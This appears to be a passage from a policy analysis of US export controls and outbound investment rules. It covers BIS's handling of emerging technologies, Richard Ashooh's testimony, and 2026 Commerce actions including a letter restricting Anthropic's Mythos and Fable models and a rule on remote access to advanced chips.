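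The Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made the fullest case in a report of January 2024. Congress had dropped the joint-venture clause from FIRRMA, it argued, in exchange for the duty to identify technologies in section 1758. If BIS did not perform that duty, Congress had given up the CFIUS power and got little in return. The report counted no controls at all on foundational technologies. It said that nearly all the controls on emerging ones had come through Wassenaar, which takes several years, so that by the time a control arrived the technology had already "emerged". (This overlooks the Australia Group's large share, but that body also works by consensus.)

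Commerce told the senators that the search was continuous and had no end point. Pelter gave the commission a fuller defence in September 2021, saying that critics who were waiting for a separate list had misunderstood the process, because BIS adds new technologies to the existing Commerce Control List. Pelter added that BIS had to bring in the agencies that fund advanced research, which had little experience of export controls, and that technologies existing only in theory were hard to define. Pelter also argued that the United States was only one of several leading countries in many of these fields, which weakened the case for acting alone. Export Compliance Daily reported that Pelter took the criticism "to heart" but would not give up the multilateral approach for the sake of speed.

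Wolf asked the same commission for patience. Engineers can take a missile apart and list the components that matter, he said, but they cannot do that with "artificial intelligence". He also thought the critics were judging BIS too soon. Neither Congress nor the Trump administration had defined "national security" for technologies with no direct link to weapons, and until someone did, he argued, nobody could say whether BIS was moving too slowly or too fast. But he had no explanation for the two years BIS took to request comments on foundational technologies.

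Multilateral rulemaking accounts for some of the delay. More than 40 countries, including Russia, must agree to a Wassenaar control, and Gibson Dunn suggested that seeking joint adoption had delayed the October 2020 controls. The pandemic also disrupted the regimes' work in Ashooh's last few months. The House committee went too far in claiming that Congress meant BIS to control technologies before the government understood them. Officials cannot judge whether a technology is essential to national security, or whether foreign companies have it, without understanding it fairly well.

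But section 1758 did not require officials to wait for other countries, and the geospatial control showed that BIS could act first. Some of the delay also came after the allies had agreed. The U.S. Department of Commerce said its October 2020 controls carried out decisions made at Wassenaar's December 2019 meeting, ten months earlier.

Lack of staff probably explains more than Commerce's defenders acknowledged in public. Hirschhorn told the Senate that BIS was "one deep", so if the engineer who reviewed machine tools broke a leg, nobody else could do the work. He thought its budget of about $114 million should be at least $130 million. House committee staff heard that at one point only one BIS employee could operate the system for publishing regulations. That account is second-hand, but it fits Hirschhorn's description. Nikakhtar gave the committee a less charitable explanation, that BIS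 saw itself more as an export promotion agency than as a national security regulator.

It is hard to say how much of the delay Ashooh caused. He ran export policy under Nikakhtar, other departments had to clear every rule, and he did not publicly explain the missed dates. Before the law passed, he had told Congress why he preferred small steps and controls adopted jointly with allies, and that preference probably slowed the work on emerging technologies. It cannot explain the missing notice on foundational technologies, because BIS could ask the American public for comments without any ally's consent.

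## Ashooh's later advice and government practice up to 2026

Ashooh testified to Congress again in September 2022, February 2023 and January 2024. By then the debate had moved to outbound investment, or American investment in foreign companies. Neither CFIUS nor export controls generally covered such deals, so an American fund could finance a Chinese chip company that American suppliers could not sell to without a licence. Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn had proposed a law that would make companies report certain investments and let the president block some of them.

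Ashooh did not mention Lam Research, his employer since 2020, in any of his three written statements. In 2022 and 2023 he said he was testifying as a former official, although the chairman introduced him as a Lam executive at the 2022 hearing (Senate Banking Committee, *Examining Outbound Investment*, 2023). In 2024 he described his comments as his own. In October 2022 Lam told investors that new US controls on exports to China could reduce its sales the following year by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Ashooh's arguments may still be right, but his experience at BIS isn't enough reason to accept them.

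### The advice of September 2022

In *Statement of Richard Ashooh*, Ashooh (2022) drew three recommendations from his experience with ECRA and FIRRMA. He first asked Congress to define the threat it wanted to address, warning that "if everything is a threat, then nothing is." He cited the 2018 dispute over joint ventures, which Congress could settle once it narrowed the concern to technology transfer.

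Ashooh also wanted agencies to work from the same definitions. Export rules already sorted countries by risk, so the Treasury had not needed to write its own country criteria for CFIUS after 2018. He thought any screening of outbound investment should use the same technology and country lists.

His third recommendation was to amend existing powers before creating an "entirely new regime". He also asked for some coordination with allies, and for public input because the rules could hold back billions of dollars of investment.

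Pat Toomey, the committee's senior Republican, pressed the witnesses to say what existing law failed to cover. Ashooh saw only one gap, "cash money", and admitted that he had not seen an example of it at BIS. His experience is weak evidence that such cases were rare, because BIS sees licence applications and CFIUS filings, and a purely financial deal abroad would normally produce neither.

Toomey suggested that the real worry was know-how, since China had plenty of money. Ashooh replied that the EAR already covered know-how because they define technology mainly as information. A control can therefore apply to a product's manual as well as the product. The EAR do cover technical information, but Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a professor at Indiana University, described other benefits of investment that export controls do not reach. For example, a venture investor can introduce a start-up to customers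 and further investors, and a multinational can teach local suppliers how to manage quality.

BIS had recently used section 1758 to control a type of chip-design software. Bauerle Danzman gave the hypothetical case of an American company investing in a Chinese firm that was trying to write its own version. Export controls would not stop the deal if no controlled American technology changed hands. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, described the same gap for chip companies in the House Financial Services Committee's *Combatting the Economic Threat from China* (2023).

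In this exchange, Bauerle Danzman had the better argument about the size of the gap. But she declined to discuss real transactions in public, and she acknowledged that the available data were too coarse to assess the security risk of individual deals. She and Ashooh agreed that any review should start from the export control lists, and disagreed mainly about whether the government needed a separate system to apply them.

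Robert Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, cautioned that the entries on those lists are very specific, so a control on one application of AI should not prevent investment in all AI. The 2020 control on geospatial software, for example, covers one kind of program, but an investor buys a share of a whole company. Someone would still have to decide how much of a company's work must involve a listed technology before the rule applied.

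### Using "support" to reach financing

Ashooh proposed closing the cash gap with the definition of "support" that BIS had added to the EAR after he left. The regulations restrict some activities of "U.S. persons", including American citizens and companies, even when no American product is involved. A U.S. person needs a licence to give support, which includes financing, to certain foreign weapons programmes and military-intelligence bodies.

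Suppose an American fund wants to invest in a foreign company that it knows makes parts for a missile programme covered by the rule. No goods or designs leave the United States, so the usual licence requirements for exports do not apply. But the investment could count as support, and the fund would then need a licence. If the fund invests in a commercial chip start-up with no link to a restricted use or user, the definition of support has no effect.

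To cover the start-up, BIS would have to extend the restriction to companies working on listed technologies, and might need new authority from Congress to do so. Ashooh called the definition a "hook" and said the idea needed further study. In January 2024 he asked Congress and the executive branch to define the term more clearly.

The proposal was practical because investors and officials could have used existing technical definitions. The definition of support also covers services, so a wider version might have reached some of the business advice that worried Bauerle Danzman, though Ashooh did not make that argument in his statements. The main drawback was that BIS would have had to learn how to find and assess investments when it already lacked staff for its existing work.

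### Working with a few allies or acting alone

Ashooh put much more weight on allies after 2022. At a hearing in September 2022, he asked for "some consideration" of alignment with partner countries. On October 7, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China before Japan and the Netherlands, the other main equipment suppliers, had adopted matching controls. At a later hearing, Ashooh (2023), in *Statement of Richard Ashooh*, called alignment a "high priority" and warned that unilateral policy "will ultimately fail". His testimony may have changed because of what he learned from the BIS decision, Lam's commercial interest, or both.

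In the 2023 statement, Ashooh also warned policymakers to "cause no harm" to the innovation they wanted to protect, and he repeated the warning in 2024. He was concerned that American companies would lose sales to foreign suppliers under a unilateral control and have less to spend on research.

In *Statement of Richard Ashooh*, Ashooh (2024) proposed agreements among the few countries that lead in quantum computing, AI and semiconductors. The agreements would cover the financing of these technologies as well as exports, and would operate separately from Wassenaar and the other multilateral regimes, which he considered unsuited to complex supply chains.

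A smaller group should be able to agree faster, and Russia could not hold up a decision as it can at Wassenaar. But if a leading supplier refused to join, its companies could take the business that the members had given up.

The October 2022 controls are also the best argument against waiting for allies. If the United States had negotiated first, Chinese buyers could have stocked up on American equipment during the talks. It also had some leverage over other suppliers because much foreign equipment depended on American parts and software. Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own controls, which took effect in July and September 2023, though neither copied the American rules in full and both might have acted anyway.

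Ashooh's prediction is more convincing for controls that stay unilateral. A country can act alone for a while if its companies make something that is hard to replace, but this gives foreign competitors a reason to develop a substitute. Ashooh explained that risk well but gave too little attention to what China could buy while allies were still negotiating.

Ashooh's answers in January 2024, summarised in the trade association SIFMA's *Better Investment Barriers* (2024), were less consistent than his written advice. Andy Barr, who had a bill to sanction named Chinese companies, asked whether rules for whole sectors would leave enforcement to the government or to business. Ashooh was unsure, called this the main problem with sector rules and said he agreed with Barr's approach.

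But a list of named companies can miss a new start-up that a technology-based rule would cover. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said at the same hearing that such lists are reactive and that each listing takes lengthy analysis.

Ashooh also said that ideally China would become more economically and technologically dependent on the United States. This dependence could give the U.S. government leverage, but it requires continued sales to China, which would benefit Lam.

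### Outbound investment rules and the controls of September 2024

The government chose to create a new system for outbound investment. President Biden ordered it in August 2023, and the Treasury's rule took effect on January 2, 2025. The rule bans some investments in Chinese companies that work on certain chips, quantum technologies or AI systems, and requires investors to report others. For example, an American investor generally cannot fund a Chinese company to develop an AI model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

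Investors must determine themselves whether the rule covers a deal, so they bear much of the burden Barr had asked about. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and extended it to hypersonic systems and high-performance computing.

The Treasury's rule created the separate regime Ashooh had advised against, but it had several features he wanted. The Treasury asked for public comments twice before finishing the rule, limited it to three fields and took some of its chip thresholds from export controls.

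Export policy moved closer to Ashooh's proposal for controls among small groups of allies. On September 6, 2024, BIS introduced worldwide licence requirements for certain quantum computers, chip-making equipment and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced chips. It made an exception for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

For example, an American company generally doesn't need to apply for a licence to ship a quantum computer to a partner country that controls the same type of computer, but it does need one if the country has no matching control. This exception gives other governments a reason to adopt matching controls.

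The system was still looser than the one Ashooh had described eight months earlier. Each country kept its own rules, and the controls did not extend to financing. There is no evidence that his testimony influenced the controls.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce used a much less formal method to control AI models when Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to the American AI company Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

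Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relayed a Reuters report that the reason for the controls was Lutnick's concern that military-intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

Anthropic had only just released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it responded to a control on foreigners by turning off both models for everyone, including American customers.

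Mayer Brown called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. Users of these models send requests to a server without receiving a copy of the model. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had long held that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download the software or receive its code or other controlled technology.

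The restrictions lasted 18 days. Lutnick partly lifted them on June 26 by allowing a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a June 30 letter under which a licence was "no longer required" to export or transfer either model.

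Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He said the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not require formal approval from the other departments.

A newspaper had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about the models with the White House before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler would not confirm this but said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026), which reported the hearing, gives no details of the evaluation's findings.

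Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. It said the order did not meet those standards. It also suggested that the order came from a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before funding more enforcement.

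HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited the part of section 1758 on interim controls. But that part concerns technologies that the interagency process has already identified. Kessler's comparison with licence applications does not explain why BIS could skip identification. BIS has other powers to send such letters, so the omission does not settle whether the order was lawful.

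The full section 1758 process would have required officials to check whether foreign companies had similar models and invite public comment. BIS could reasonably argue that these steps would take too long for a model already on sale. It could have sent the letter first and then begun work on a general rule, but it lifted the control without publishing a threshold for other developers.

The letter clearly identified the restricted products. But a competitor with an equally capable model could keep selling it abroad, and could not tell which capability would lead to a similar order. In 2022 Ashooh had told senators that the strength of export controls was their specificity, because trade could continue freely outside the restrictions. The Anthropic letter gave companies less certainty about what they could sell abroad than an entry on the Commerce Control List would. Ashooh has made no known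 public comment on the case.

Kessler expected more rules on advanced models and pointed to a June executive order, which set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models, which makes the arrangement sound less voluntary.

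### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS regulated remote access to advanced chips through a published rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Previously, Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad that used chips they could not import without a licence. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

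The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. Existing data centres above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days to keep serving these customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

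Unlike the Anthropic letter, the rule sets a numerical threshold for every exporter and is open to public comment. But its requirements are already in force, while companies have until mid-January 2027 to comment on them. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they buy.
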